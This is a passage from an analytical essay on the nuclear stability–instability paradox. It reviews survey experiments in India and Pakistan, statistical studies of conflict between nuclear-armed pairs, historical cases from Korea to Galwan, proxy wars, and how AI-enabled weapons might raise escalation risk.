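| Low-yield nuclear | 38% | 45% | about 40% |
| High-yield nuclear | 12% | 31% | about 30% |

Pakistanis were much more willing to use nuclear weapons if India had used one first, while a Pakistani first use made little difference to Indians' willingness. Around seven in ten Indians chose a nuclear reply even to a conventional attack, although their government's no-first-use policy rules out such a reply.

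The vivid descriptions reduced Indian support for the high-yield strike only slightly, by about five percentage points, and only when Pakistan's attack had been conventional. They had no similar effect among Pakistanis overall. The effect was larger among people who felt far warmer towards their compatriots than towards the rival's citizens, a group that included 53% of Indians and 42% of Pakistanis. Without the descriptions, these respondents were ten or eleven points more likely than others to want the high-yield strike, but the difference disappeared when the descriptions were included.

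The experiment probably overstates how many people would want nuclear war. Respondents could not choose to do nothing or to negotiate. Making the low-yield and conventional strikes equally deadly isolated the effect of the weapon, but it also removed an obvious reason to avoid the nuclear one. The interviews took place two years before the fighting of May 2025, and respondents did not face the consequences of their answers. The difference between the countries is also uncertain, because people may answer differently by telephone than in person.

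Even so, the results count against the theory behind the Nasr. Both publics seem to regard small nuclear weapons as usable, which supports Pakistan's claim that its threat is credible. But the threat protects Pakistan only if it makes India hold back, and the Indian respondents showed little sign of wanting their government to do so. In a real crisis, Indian leaders would know far more than these respondents about what might follow, and could ignore their views. They would face a backlash if they did, since even the ceasefire of May 2025 brought senior Indian officials a wave of online abuse.

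## What the record of all nuclear-armed pairs shows

India and Pakistan get most of the attention in this literature because they fight, which makes them a poor test on their own. Bailo and Goldsmith (2021), in *No paradox here?*, object that a theory will look true if scholars mainly study the pairs of states that seem to fit it. They also doubt that case studies can settle what leaders were thinking. Kapur, for instance, cited India's army chief as saying that concern for world opinion kept India behind the Line of Control in 1999, while Ganguly dismissed that explanation and attributed India's restraint to Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Statistical studies avoid the question of motives by comparing how often nuclear-armed states and other states fight.

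### Counting disputes

Each observation in these studies is a pair of states in a single year, such as India and Pakistan in 1999 or Tanzania and Turkey in 1999. For each observation, researchers record whether the states had a militarised dispute, meaning that one threatened, displayed or used force against the other. They count wars separately, usually defining them as conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. They compare pairs in which both states have nuclear weapons with pairs in which one or neither does. A "nuclear pair" here is any two nuclear-armed states, including allies such as Britain and France.

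Bailo and Goldsmith used data on 167 countries from 1954 to 2010. They gave each pair of countries a yearly conflict score, which is zero if there was no dispute and rises with the level of hostility and the number of deaths.

| States in the pair with nuclear weapons | Pairs | Pair-years | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |
| One | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Neither | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |

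On these averages, nuclear pairs look about twenty-five times as violent as pairs without nuclear weapons. But 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs had no conflict, and five pairs produced about 85% of the total: India–Pakistan, US–China, US–Soviet Union, US–Pakistan and Soviet Union–China. India and Pakistan account for less than 2% of the nuclear pair-years but roughly a quarter of the conflict. The figure in the bottom row is low because most of those 13,813 pairs resemble Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about and little means of reaching each other.

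### The 2.7 million figure

*Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis* (Rauchhaus 2009) found what the paradox predicts. When both states had nuclear weapons, the odds of war dropped steeply, but the states took more risks in lesser disputes. When only one state had them, both disputes and wars were more likely. *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict* (Bell and Miller 2015) reported that, by Rauchhaus's estimate, nuclear pairs were some 2.7 million times less likely to go to war. Using other methods, it found no significant difference between nuclear pairs and other pairs, either in wars or in lesser conflict.

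The raw numbers show why the huge estimate collapsed. *Separation and Rare Events* (Beiser-McGrath, 2020) tabulates Rauchhaus's data and finds no wars in 805 nuclear pair-years, against 62 wars in about 455,000 others, or about one war per 7,300 pair-years. At that rate, 805 pair-years would produce about 0.11 wars on average, so there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none even if nuclear weapons had no effect.

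The 2.7 million came from how logistic regression, the usual method, treats a group with no wars. The method estimates how much each factor multiplies the odds of war. If no nuclear pair ever went to war, the best-fitting multiplier is zero, which is minus infinity on the logarithmic scale used in the calculation. A computer program searching for that value produces ever lower estimates on this scale until its stopping rule ends the search. Odds 2.7 million times lower correspond to about −14.8, a number that depends on when the program stopped and provides almost no information about war. Statisticians call this problem separation.

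Bell and Miller dealt with separation by using a penalised method, which pulls extreme estimates back towards moderate ones. Beiser-McGrath showed that a common method of this type can overcorrect. In the simplest case, it is equivalent to adding half an observation to every cell of the table. The nuclear pairs then have half a war in 806 pair-years, and the other pairs have 62.5 wars in about 455,000. Nuclear pairs now appear about four and a half times more likely to fight a war, although the data contain no such war. (Beiser-McGrath rounded both rates first and got six.)

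Bell and Miller also controlled for other factors, so this does not prove that their estimate was wrong. But a finding of "no significant difference" in data like these leaves open whether nuclear weapons prevent wars. The count of zero wars among nuclear pairs also depends on excluding Kargil, which many scholars consider a war. Adding that one war to the 805 pair-years would make the rate among nuclear pairs nine times the rate among other pairs.

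### How rivalry can create a false link

Lesser disputes are common enough to study, but researchers disagree about them because the effect of nuclear weapons is hard to separate from the effect of the rivalry. States that expect to fight each other have more reason to build nuclear weapons, and they also fight more. A study that doesn't account for this will attribute violence caused by the rivalry to the weapons.

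An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs of states are rivals. Rivals have a dispute in 20% of years and other pairs in 1%, and nuclear weapons don't change either rate. Both states acquire nuclear weapons in ten of the rival pairs and in ten of the 9,900 others.

| | Rival pairs | Other pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have the bomb | 2 disputes a year among 10 pairs (20%) | 0.1 among 10 (1%) | 2.1 among 20 (10.5%) |
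| Not both | 18 among 90 (20%) | 98.9 among 9,890 (1%) | 116.9 among 9,980 (1.2%) |

In the last column, nuclear pairs have disputes nine times as often as other pairs, even though nuclear weapons had no effect on the rate. If the weapons had halved the rate, nuclear pairs would still have had disputes more than four times as often as other pairs.

Comparing nuclear-armed rivals with other rivals would help separate the effect of the weapons from the effect of the rivalry. Rauchhaus's analysis did not distinguish rivals from allies, and it gave France and Britain the same weight as the United States and the Soviet Union. Bell and Miller partly addressed this by controlling for previous conflict, which may be one reason they no longer found extra disputes among nuclear-armed pairs. But if nuclear weapons make a first clash more likely, and the resulting hostility makes a second more likely,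 controlling for the first can hide the weapons' indirect contribution to the second.

Results for single states are just as sensitive to how the analysis is done. Bell and Miller found that pairs with one nuclear state were more prone to low-level conflict, apparently because states that acquire the bomb take on wider interests. Suh showed in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?* (2023) that their evidence that nuclear states start more disputes relied heavily on including every pair of states in the world and on how they pooled those pairs. Suh's summary of that work, *Revisiting the Emboldening Power of Nuclear Weapons* (2022), reported that nuclear-armed states are on average no more likely than others to start disputes, and less likely to be involved in them. According to the online textbook *Dyadic Models of Conflict*, this kind of analysis gives researchers many choices, which leaves plenty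 of room for disagreement.

Nuclear weapons could also have large effects that cancel out in the average. Bell and Macdonald (2019) argue that nuclear crises follow several different logics, so it is unsurprising that studies that pool them reach different answers. In the earlier worked example, raising the nuclear risk of a full war stopped the stronger challenger and emboldened the weaker one. A data set with one challenger of each kind would therefore contain one attack before the risk rose and one after.

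### Secure arsenals and indirect conflict

Most of these studies test whether possessing nuclear weapons leads to conflict, whereas Snyder's claim was about how secure the two arsenals are. Kroenig and Trager tested something closer to his claim, looking only at nuclear-armed pairs, which had 46 disputes between 1950 and 1992. They treated a pair as stable if each state could reliably deliver nuclear weapons to the other's homeland, judging this mainly by whether its missiles or bombers had the range to get from one capital to the other. Stable pairs were about ten and a half times as likely to have a dispute as unstable pairs, a 950% increase.

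That is the strongest statistical support for Snyder's version, though it rests on few cases. The measure is also crude, because a state that can reach an enemy's capital may not have weapons that would survive that enemy's first strike. A state usually builds long-range weapons with particular enemies in mind, so hostility could again produce both the missiles and the disputes. Kroenig and Trager checked for this and found no sign of it. They concede that if nuclear war can start by chance, the escalation-risk mechanism may reverse the pattern, but they expect such cases to be exceptions.

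All these counts can miss much of the conflict the paradox is supposed to explain. Pakistan's support for militants in Kashmir during the 1990s did not require Pakistani soldiers to fight Indian ones, and the superpowers fought each other largely by backing sides in other countries' wars. Atwell and Logan (2026), in *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb*, argue that earlier studies disagreed because they overlooked such indirect conflict. They added a measure of it to existing data, classifying conflicts by directness as well as intensity, and found that nuclear pairs were significantly more likely to engage in it. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *The Wars Nuclear Weapons Don't Prevent*, an interview with both researchers, lists proxy warfare, aid to foreign security forces, covert action and cyber operations as forms of indirect conflict.

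This finding fits the history better than a simple rise or fall in all disputes. The link is statistically significant, which means it is unlikely to be a fluke, but that does not settle what caused it. Nuclear powers tend to be large states with intelligence services, arms to give away and clients in many regions, and they would probably back opposing sides in civil wars even without the bomb. The ideological conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union also gave them reasons to do so almost anywhere. A convincing test would have to compare nuclear rivals with equally powerful and hostile states that lacked nuclear weapons, but almost no such states have existed since 1945.

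### Building an artificial comparison

Bailo and Goldsmith tried to overcome the lack of suitable comparisons by using synthetic control. For a given nuclear pair, they blended the records of several pairs that were not jointly nuclear, weighting them so that the blend closely matched the nuclear pair's conflict before both its members had the bomb. They then checked whether the nuclear pair had more conflict than the blend afterwards. Their synthetic India–Pakistan was 56.5% Egypt–Israel, 32.4% Greece–Turkey and 10.6% Nicaragua–Costa Rica, with a trace of Chile–Argentina.

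The study counts Pakistan as a nuclear state from 1990. After that year, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped, while conflict in the synthetic pair hardly changed. This supports the paradox, with two reservations. The Kashmir insurgency had broken out shortly before 1990, so its effect is hard to separate from that of nuclear weapons. And more than half of the synthetic pair comes from Egypt and Israel, which made peace in 1979, so their low level of conflict in the 1990s is a doubtful guide to how India and Pakistan would have behaved without nuclear weapons while still disputing Kashmir.

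The other two pairs they tested showed no increase. Conflict between China and India stayed close to the predicted level after 1988, when India acquired the bomb by their dating. Conflict between North Korea and the United States was lower than predicted after 2006, although they had only four years of data. The North Korean result fits poorly with Powell's model, on which they drew. North Korea, like Pakistan, is the weaker side with more at stake, so the model implies it should have become bolder.

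The North Korean result also depends on whose deaths are counted. In 2010 a North Korean submarine almost certainly sank the *Cheonan*, a South Korean warship, killing 46 of its crew. Because the dead were South Koreans, they do not count in the US–North Korean record. If nuclear weapons encouraged North Korea to attack an American ally instead of American forces, this test would not detect it.

### The Ussuri River, 1969

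China and the Soviet Union fought on their border five years after China's first nuclear test. *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (Cohen 2015) describes how Soviet patrols became more aggressive around Zhenbao, a disputed island in the Ussuri River, and seriously wounded several Chinese soldiers. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed a Soviet force there. Dozens of Soviet soldiers died in the fighting, though estimates vary widely.

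Mao Zedong then began to fear a nuclear attack. Chinese workers dug tunnels across the country, and the authorities moved people out of the cities. Mao said that the leaders should not all stay in Beijing because one atomic bomb could kill many of them. In October, China put its missile forces on their highest alert in case a plane due to bring a Soviet delegation for talks was cover for a surprise attack. The talks went ahead, and the two governments agreed on measures to prevent further clashes. China did not attack Soviet forces again.

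The Sino-Soviet border war is weaker evidence for the paradox than it first appears, because the nuclear balance was far from the stable one Snyder had in mind. China had a small, new arsenal and was years away from a missile that could reach Moscow, while the Soviet Union might have destroyed most of China's weapons in a first strike. In Kroenig and Trager's model, both sides should avoid conventional fighting when one has such an advantage, because they can foresee where it would lead. China attacked anyway, and seems to have recognised the nuclear danger only afterwards.

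The escalation-risk mechanism fits somewhat better, since China was the weaker side and the Soviet Union did not invade. But there is little sign that Mao had counted on his bomb to deter the Soviet Union, and his conduct that autumn suggests he did not trust it to. The collapse of the Sino-Soviet alliance is a simpler explanation for the fighting. Bailo and Goldsmith note that conflict between the two countries rose substantially after China got the bomb in 1964, following a quiet period that began in 1949. The two were allies for much of that period, but by 1964 they were open enemies. Tension subsided about two decades later, while both still had nuclear weapons.

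### Galwan, 2020

On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with clubs and stones in the Galwan valley, on their disputed border in Ladakh. India reported twenty dead, and China later acknowledged four. Nobody had died in fighting on that border since 1975. Both armies had guns nearby, but a 1996 agreement barred them from opening fire close to the border.

Bailo and Goldsmith's data stop a decade before the Galwan clash, so it cannot have affected their result. Including it would probably not have changed the result much, because their scale puts any death toll from 1 to 25 in its lowest band. The timing also counts against a strong paradox. China and India fought a war in 1962, when neither had nuclear weapons. Troop movements raised tension again between 1984 and 1987, but Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's visit to Beijing largely settled that dispute in 1988, the year Bailo and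 Goldsmith give for India's bomb. Conflict then stayed near zero for more than twenty years.

Changes in patrolling and road-building along the border explain why men died in 2020 and not in 2000 more plausibly than the low-risk mechanism does. The soldiers may have felt free to brawl because everyone was sure that a brawl would not turn nuclear, but everyone was equally sure during the quiet decades, so this confidence cannot explain the difference. The ban on shooting shows that two governments can also limit violence by agreement, without relying on fear of the bomb.

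### Do new nuclear states grow cautious?

In *How nuclear proliferation causes conflict* (2016), Cohen argued that leaders who have recently acquired the bomb tend to try conventional aggression, then become more careful with experience. If nuclear weapons do embolden states only for a while, studies that average over decades will understate the effect at first and overstate it later.

In an earlier article, Cohen attributes the change to fear. In laboratory experiments, people who have just seen frightening images take fewer risks if they believe they have some control over the danger. Cohen thinks leaders react the same way to a crisis in which they expect nuclear war within hours or days, and that merely knowing about the danger is not enough. Khrushchev pressed the West over Berlin and Cuba until October 1962, then stopped making such challenges. "Of course I was scared", he said that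 December. Mao had a similar scare in 1969 and, on this account, General Musharraf had one in May 2002. Deaths in the Kashmir conflict rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, but by 2012 had fallen almost to their pre-1990 level.

Cohen rightly points out, against simpler theories, that the existence of nuclear weapons cannot explain why some years were violent and others calm, since the weapons were present in both. His dates are less convincing, because he starts the Soviet period in 1959, when Khrushchev gained missiles that could reliably reach the United States, but the Chinese one in 1964, with China's first test. Counting from the first test in both cases would give the Soviet Union thirteen years of boldness instead of three. Violence also tends to fall after any peak, whatever the leaders have learned, and three cases are too few to rule out that explanation.

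Another explanation is that states become more cautious as their arsenals mature. *Nuclear weapons and territorial disputes* (2026), a study of Israel and South Africa, argues that a nuclear state can compromise over land once its deterrent is well developed, if domestic politics allow. Before then, or where voters and politicians resist compromise, it tightens its control of disputed territory. Caution would then depend on the weapons and on domestic politics, and a state could become cautious without going through a terrifying crisis.

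Later events in South Asia count against Cohen's version. The Mumbai attack came six years after the 2002 crisis scared Musharraf, and Pakistan chose to escalate in May 2025. India, which had been through the same crisis, became bolder. Cohen could answer that his theory concerns states trying to change borders, and it is true that Pakistan has not repeated Kargil.

The Soviet case is similar. Moscow left Berlin alone after 1962, but its later interventions in Africa are the kind of conflict that Atwell and Logan added to the count. A government that learns to avoid confronting its nuclear rival directly may still fight it through proxies.

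## Whether deterrence between great powers frees smaller states to fight

Some scholars conclude that nuclear deterrence between great powers gives smaller states more room to fight. In this extended version of the stability–instability paradox, two great powers deter each other while the fighting is among or against their clients. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, armed opposing sides in wars on several continents without going to war with each other. The rivalry between India and Pakistan cannot serve as a test of the extended version, because the same two states deter and fight each other.

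### Three extra premises

The extended paradox holds only if the great powers are unwilling to fight each other over a client. A state considering an attack on that client must also know this and decide differently because of it. Applying the paradox to AI deterrence would require the same premises.

A lower risk of great-power intervention does not always change a smaller state's decision to fight, though people often assume it does. Suppose a regional state would gain 6 from a war against its neighbour alone, but lose 20 if the neighbour's patron joined in. If *q* is the chance that the patron joins, attacking is worth 6 − 26*q* on average, so the state attacks when *q* is below about 23%. If deterrence between the great powers lowers *q* from 40% to 10%, it has caused a war. If it lowers *q* from 10% to 2%, the state would have attacked anyway.

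Greater stability between the patrons could also make an attack less likely. Suppose the neighbour's patron values its client's survival at 30, expects ordinary losses of 10 from defending it, and would lose 10,000 in a nuclear war. It will intervene only if it thinks the risk of nuclear war is below 0.2%. Above that, fear of escalation keeps it out, which is the same escalation-risk mechanism acting on a great power. If the patron came to believe that a clash with its rival would stay conventional, it would defend its client, and the attacker would have more to fear unless its own patron became equally willing to fight.

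### Park's strategic ceiling

*Nuclear Opportunism and the Strategic Ceiling* (Park, 2026) applies the extended paradox to the wars of 2025. Park, a South Korean army officer and researcher, argues that nuclear weapons place a "strategic ceiling" over a conflict, beneath which states can fight hard without expecting total war. In Park's account, the ceiling between Washington and Moscow also applies to their clients' wars. Neither great power will let a regional war become nuclear, so the war stays local but can be long and brutal.

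Park combines this with the political scientist Mark Bell's work on how states use nuclear weapons for more than deterrence. A nuclear-armed state may take territory because others are afraid to stop it, or may feel secure enough to ignore its allies' advice. These effects come from the attacker's own weapons and would exist even if no great powers were deterring each other. Israel and Russia, the attackers in Park's two patron-client cases, both have nuclear weapons, so it is hard to separate the effects of their own weapons from those of deterrence between great powers.

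### Israel and Iran, June 2025

In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran's nuclear and military sites in a twelve-day war. Park argues that Israel could attack with confidence because Russia, Iran's partner, would not risk a clash with the United States. In Park's view, Israel's nuclear status also let it ignore American calls for restraint, and its nuclear monopoly in the Middle East limited how far Iran could retaliate.

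Israel would probably have attacked Iran in 2025 regardless of relations between Washington and Moscow. Park accepts that Israel feared Iran would soon be able to build a bomb. Israel had bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981, during the Cold War, and another in Syria in 2007, when Russia was much weaker. It also had a good opportunity in 2025 because it had badly damaged Iran's air defences and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah the year before. Deterrence between the United States and Russia was decades old, so it does not explain the timing.

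Russia had no treaty obligation to defend Iran, and its army was fighting in Ukraine. Russia had little reason to send forces even without any fear of the United States, so *q* was probably low already.

Israel's nuclear monopoly is a more plausible influence, since it offered some protection against disaster. But Iran is hundreds of miles from Israel and could not have invaded it even if Israel had no nuclear weapons. Park says Israeli leaders calculated that Iran could not threaten their country's existence without risking nuclear retaliation, but quotes no Israeli official saying so. The United States also soon joined the attack, bombing three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June, which fits poorly with the view that Israel was a client defying its patron.

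The United States and Israel attacked Iran together on 28 February 2026, starting a second and much longer war. Russia gave Iran intelligence and later missiles, but did not join the fighting. This supports the premise that great powers avoid fighting each other over clients, but it does not show that their caution frees smaller states to fight, because this time a great power was one of the attackers.

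### Ukraine

The attacker in Ukraine was also a great power. Park argues that Russia's arsenal encouraged it to invade and discouraged NATO from intervening. NATO countries sent Ukraine weapons and intelligence but no combat troops, and refused to enforce a no-fly zone. The evidence for this restraint is good, but it concerns the effect of Russia's own weapons, so it is of little help in judging whether smaller states feel freer to attack.

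Park also describes the ceiling as one that states believe to be unbreakable, but NATO governments held back from sending troops because they thought doing so might break it and lead to nuclear war.

It is harder to judge how much the nuclear balance contributed to the invasion. Jenne and Siroky (2023) point out in *The Return of Great Power Proxy Wars?* that Ukraine was outside NATO and received no Western arms until 2014, and they think it probably looked "undefended" to Russian leaders. Two months before the invasion, President Joe Biden also publicly ruled out sending American troops. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have much smaller armies than Ukraine and live under the same nuclear balance, but they belong to NATO, and Russia has not invaded them. This suggests that a patron's commitment to its client matters more than whether the great powers deter each other. Even so, Russia might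 have hesitated in 2022 if it had had no nuclear weapons and had expected NATO to fight.

Park is more persuasive on why the war has lasted. For more than two years the United States barred Ukraine from firing American weapons into Russia, largely for fear of escalation. NATO helped Ukraine avoid defeat by sending weapons, but its caution also helped Russia avoid defeat. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that European, Ukrainian and American officials were still preparing for peace talks with Russia in early December 2026. Nuclear deterrence may therefore have lengthened the war, although it did not start it.

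Azerbaijan has no nuclear weapons, so its 2023 offensive against the Armenian enclave of Nagorno-Karabakh is a clearer test. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) attributes the attack partly to the war in Ukraine, which had distracted Armenia's patron, Russia. That distraction gave a smaller state more freedom to fight, but a patron can be distracted without any nuclear deterrence between great powers.

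### How common were proxy wars?

Jenne and Siroky studied civil wars over control of a government between 1975 and 2015, and recorded which side the five permanent members of the UN Security Council took each year. In 62% of conflict-years, great powers intervened only to support the government. They stayed out in 18%, and intervened only against the government in 8%. Rival powers backed opposite sides in 11%.

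Jenne and Siroky think nuclear deterrence is a main reason for the low figure, because it discourages great powers from interfering in a rival's client states. If so, deterrence prevents some proxy wars as well as encouraging others. Their data leave out Korea, most of the Vietnam War and all wars over territory. The data also measure what patrons did, so they cannot show whether attackers felt bolder. They are compatible with Atwell and Logan's finding that nuclear pairs engage in more indirect conflict than other pairs, because such conflict can be rare overall and still be more common among nuclear powers.

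*Deterrence Without Peace* argues that nuclear weapons made proxy wars more frequent and more destructive by making them seem like a lesser kind of war. It compares Korea and Ukraine with the Spanish Civil War of 1936–39. Three wars are too few to show that proxy wars became more frequent, and Germany, Italy and the Soviet Union all intervened in Spain before nuclear weapons existed.

### Korea, 1950

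Kim Il Sung began asking for Soviet support to invade South Korea soon after founding North Korea in 1948. Stalin refused for more than a year, mainly because he feared that the United States would intervene and draw the Soviet Union into a major war. On 30 January 1950, Stalin sent word that he would "assist" Kim. Soviet documents published by the Wilson Center show that Kim and the Soviet ambassador took this as approval to plan an offensive.

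Stalin gave his final consent in April, after Kim assured him that the South would fall within weeks, before the Americans could rescue it. The historian Kathryn Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Stalin would never have agreed if Washington had made clear that it would defend South Korea.

Historians still argue about whether Stalin wanted the Americans to stay out of the Korean War. In August 1950 he wrote to the Czechoslovak president, Klement Gottwald, that the war was distracting the United States from Europe and would exhaust it if China joined in. In *Did Stalin Lure the United States into the Korean War?*, Donggil Kim takes the letter as evidence that Stalin had hoped for American intervention from the start. William Stueck replies that Stalin was reassuring a nervous ally after the Americans had intervened, and that his insistence on a quick victory shows he preferred them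 to stay away. Stueck's reading is more convincing, because if Stalin had wanted to trap the United States in Korea, he would have had no reason to demand a war too short for it to join.

On this reading, Stalin restrained North Korea because he feared a great-power war, and relented only when he judged the danger small enough. He also made sure that others would bear most of that danger. When Kim later asked for troops, Stalin told him to "Ask China", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mao, Stalin Gave Kim OK to Wage War, Documents Say*.

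The Korean War is poor evidence that nuclear stability encourages smaller states to fight. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only in August 1949 and could not yet threaten American cities as the United States could threaten Soviet ones. North Korea also wrongly expected the United States not to intervene.

### The Middle East, 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973 to recover territory lost in 1967. Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons by then, so its regional monopoly had not deterred them. *The October War and U.S. Policy* (Burr, 2003), which draws on declassified American records, explains that President Anwar Sadat wanted a limited war that would bring the United States into negotiations, because diplomacy had stalled and Washington seemed in no hurry to revive it.

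Moscow did not encourage Sadat. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, had warned President Richard Nixon in June that war might break out unless the superpowers promoted talks, and the Soviets learned of Sadat's decision only in October. If the calm between the superpowers contributed to the war, it was probably by making Washington complacent about the Middle East. Sadat was trying to get a superpower's attention, much as Pakistan did over Kashmir.

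American policy towards Israel changed twice during the crisis. Before the war, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger advised Israel not to strike first. Once the fighting began, both superpowers flew weapons to their clients. By 21 October Israel was winning, and Kissinger had agreed with Brezhnev in Moscow on a ceasefire to start the next day. Kissinger then cabled that he would understand if the Israelis needed extra time. On 22 October he told Prime Minister Golda Meir that there would be "no violent protests from Washington" if Israeli forces moved overnight.

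The Israelis used the time to surround Egypt's Third Army. Brezhnev protested over the emergency hotline on 23 October, suspecting that Kissinger had made a secret deal. Washington now pressed Israel to stop, warning of a "severe deterioration" in relations if the offensive continued. Kissinger later wrote of a "sinking feeling" that he might have emboldened the Israelis.

On the evening of 24 October, Brezhnev proposed sending Soviet and American troops to Egypt together and said the Soviet Union might otherwise have to act alone. According to the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, American officials responded by putting their forces on DEFCON 3, a higher state of alert, to deter a Soviet intervention. The Office of the Historian's *Arab-Israeli Crisis and War, 1973* records that they also asked Sadat to withdraw his request for Soviet troops.

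A former Soviet official recalled that nobody in the Politburo had intended to send troops and that Brezhnev had added the threat himself. Radchenko (2018), in *Brezhnev and Nixon*, likewise blames bad crisis management rather than a Soviet plan to undermine American influence. But the Americans did not know this. Kissinger then pressed Israel to let food and other non-military supplies reach the trapped army. Burr attributes this pressure partly to the need to avoid a confrontation with Moscow.

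### When patrons restrain their clients

A patron that fears being drawn into a war has a reason to stop its client from attacking, and this fear led Stalin to hold back North Korea in 1949. The same fear can make an attack easier when the patron supports the victim, because it may leave the victim to fight alone. In 2022, fear of being drawn in limited what NATO would do for Ukraine.

Both kinds of fear can operate in the same war, so the result depends partly on how much influence the attacker's patron has. Kim Il Sung needed Soviet equipment, and by late October 1973 Israel was relying on an American airlift, so neither could easily ignore a patron's wishes. But a patron that sees little danger may not use its influence. Kissinger could have pressed Israel to halt on 22 October, but he waited until Moscow objected.

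Patrons can also prepare for the problem. Mehta (2023) argues in *The Patron's Dilemma* that the more credible a promise of nuclear protection is, the more likely the protected state is to behave aggressively. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risks when someone else will bear some of the consequences. Mehta recommends that patrons limit their obligations, so that clients are unsure of being rescued from wars they start. But an enemy may notice the same uncertainty and attack, as North Korea did in 1950 when American intentions toward South Korea were too vague.

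Some states may even want a reckless ally. Benson, Meirowitz and Ramsay note that an ally's readiness to act aggressively can strengthen deterrence, which makes the alliance more attractive.

Statistical evidence suggests that protected clients win better bargains without fighting. In *The Unforeseen Consequences of Extended Deterrence*, Narang and Mehta (2019) examined crises from 1950 to 2000 and found no evidence that a patron's nuclear umbrella made war or lower-level violence more likely. They argue that protected clients did demand more, but other states made concessions to avoid a costly fight.

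This finding weakens the extended paradox as a theory of war, but not necessarily as a theory of coercion. The test is indirect because the study compared clients with and without nuclear protection, rather than periods of greater and lesser stability between patrons. Patrons may also avoid promising to protect the most reckless states, which would make nuclear protection look safer than it is.

### From proxy war to great-power war

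Kempkey and colleagues reverse the question and ask whether smaller wars could lead to a war between great powers. Their model multiplies four factors:

rate of smaller conflicts × great-power involvement × escalation × (1 − de-escalation).

The second factor is the chance that great powers join a conflict on opposite sides, the third is the chance that their involvement produces pressure to escalate, and the fourth is the chance that nobody relieves that pressure. They call the product the probability of great-power war given a smaller conflict. But the product includes the rate of smaller conflicts, so it is better read as the expected number of great-power wars over a given period.

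The model comes without numbers, but an invented example shows how it behaves. Suppose there are 60 smaller conflicts a year, great powers back opposite sides in 10% of them, 5% of those produce a serious confrontation, and diplomats defuse 98% of the confrontations. That gives 0.006 great-power wars a year, or about one every 170 years. If the first two percentages rise to 12% and 6%, and diplomats defuse only 96% of confrontations, the risk nearly triples. Most of the increase comes from the last change, which doubles the share of confrontations that nobody defuses, from 2% to 4%.

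None of the dozens of Cold War proxy conflicts became a direct US–Soviet war. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the danger was high and that governments managed it, sometimes barely. American early-warning systems produced 1,152 moderately serious false alarms between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. Great powers' commitments to defend an ally failed to stop the adversary from escalating in 41% of 58 cases. The false alarms show that nuclear deterrence was fragile in general, but not that proxy wars made it more fragile.

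Luck could explain why no proxy war became a superpower war, just as it could explain the absence of wars between nuclear-armed pairs. If fifty proxy wars had each carried a 1% chance of becoming a superpower war, there would still have been about a 60% chance that none did. The count of zero also covers only the United States and the Soviet Union. If China was a great power in 1950, the count is at least one, because American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea for more than two years.

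The paper credits four things with containing the danger. The superpowers had channels for talking to each other, had hours rather than seconds to decide, and recognised each other's nuclear red lines. Patrons also had only loose control over their proxies, so a proxy's actions did not automatically commit its patron.

AI could weaken some of these protections. An autonomous weapon might misidentify a target and hit a great power's forces, shared surveillance could draw patrons deeper into a war, and AI-generated disinformation could confuse leaders during a crisis. Kempkey and colleagues therefore expect AI to raise the risk that proxy conflicts lead to great-power war, but consider the increase uncertain and possibly small. AI might also lower the risk by improving early warning and crisis communication, and proxies can lower it by letting a patron deny involvement. Russia worked largely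 through proxies in eastern Ukraine from 2014, and the sharpest escalation with NATO came when it gave up that approach and invaded in 2022.

This last point shows a weakness in the model, which multiplies involvement and escalation as if they rose independently. If deeper involvement comes with better ways of hiding it, escalation could fall as involvement grows.

The paper lists India and Pakistan among today's dangerous cases and says they now have opposing great-power patrons for the first time. That overlooks the 1971 war, when the Soviet Union backed India while the United States and China supported Pakistan. The United States sent an aircraft carrier to the Bay of Bengal, but neither superpower joined the fighting.

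## AI-enabled weapons in conflicts between nuclear-armed rivals

AI could lead nuclear-armed rivals to fight more often by making limited force look less risky and easier to control, because drones don't endanger pilots and better targeting kills fewer bystanders. It may also make each fight more likely to turn nuclear, because a conflict is harder to control when events move faster and leaders understand less of what is happening.

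AI-enabled weapons could make limited conflicts both more frequent and more likely to end in nuclear war, and these two effects multiply. Suppose two rivals fight one limited conflict every five years, each with a 0.1% chance of ending in nuclear war. The risk of nuclear war is then 0.02% a year. If AI doubles both the number of conflicts and the danger of each, the yearly risk rises to 0.08%. But if leaders notice that each conflict has become twice as dangerous and fight only once every ten years, the yearly risk stays at 0.02%. The risk is therefore greatest when leaders fail to see the added danger.

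### Johnson's argument

In *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, Johnson (2024) calls the upper limit that nuclear weapons supposedly place on such conflicts "illusory". He contrasts two models of the paradox. In the "red-line" model, both sides' fear of nuclear war makes small attacks fairly safe, which is the low-risk mechanism. In the "brinkmanship" model, every small attack carries some unavoidable risk of nuclear war, and states exploit that risk to win concessions. This is close to the escalation-risk mechanism, although the attacker need not be the weaker side.

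Johnson thinks most scholars and policymakers hold the red-line view and are too confident in it. He expects AI to make that confidence more dangerous by leaving leaders less time for second thoughts, adding confusion to operations that are already fast and complex, and creating new kinds of error when soldiers and software work together.

Better warning systems might not help. Johnson borrows Jervis's comparison to the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Better brakes do not make the game safer, because the drivers go faster to frighten each other as much as before. This argument works well for leaders who are competing to frighten each other, but less well for a government that wants to strike once and stop, as India said it did in 2016 and 2025, because that government could use better warning systems to stop sooner.

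### From a sunken boat to nuclear war

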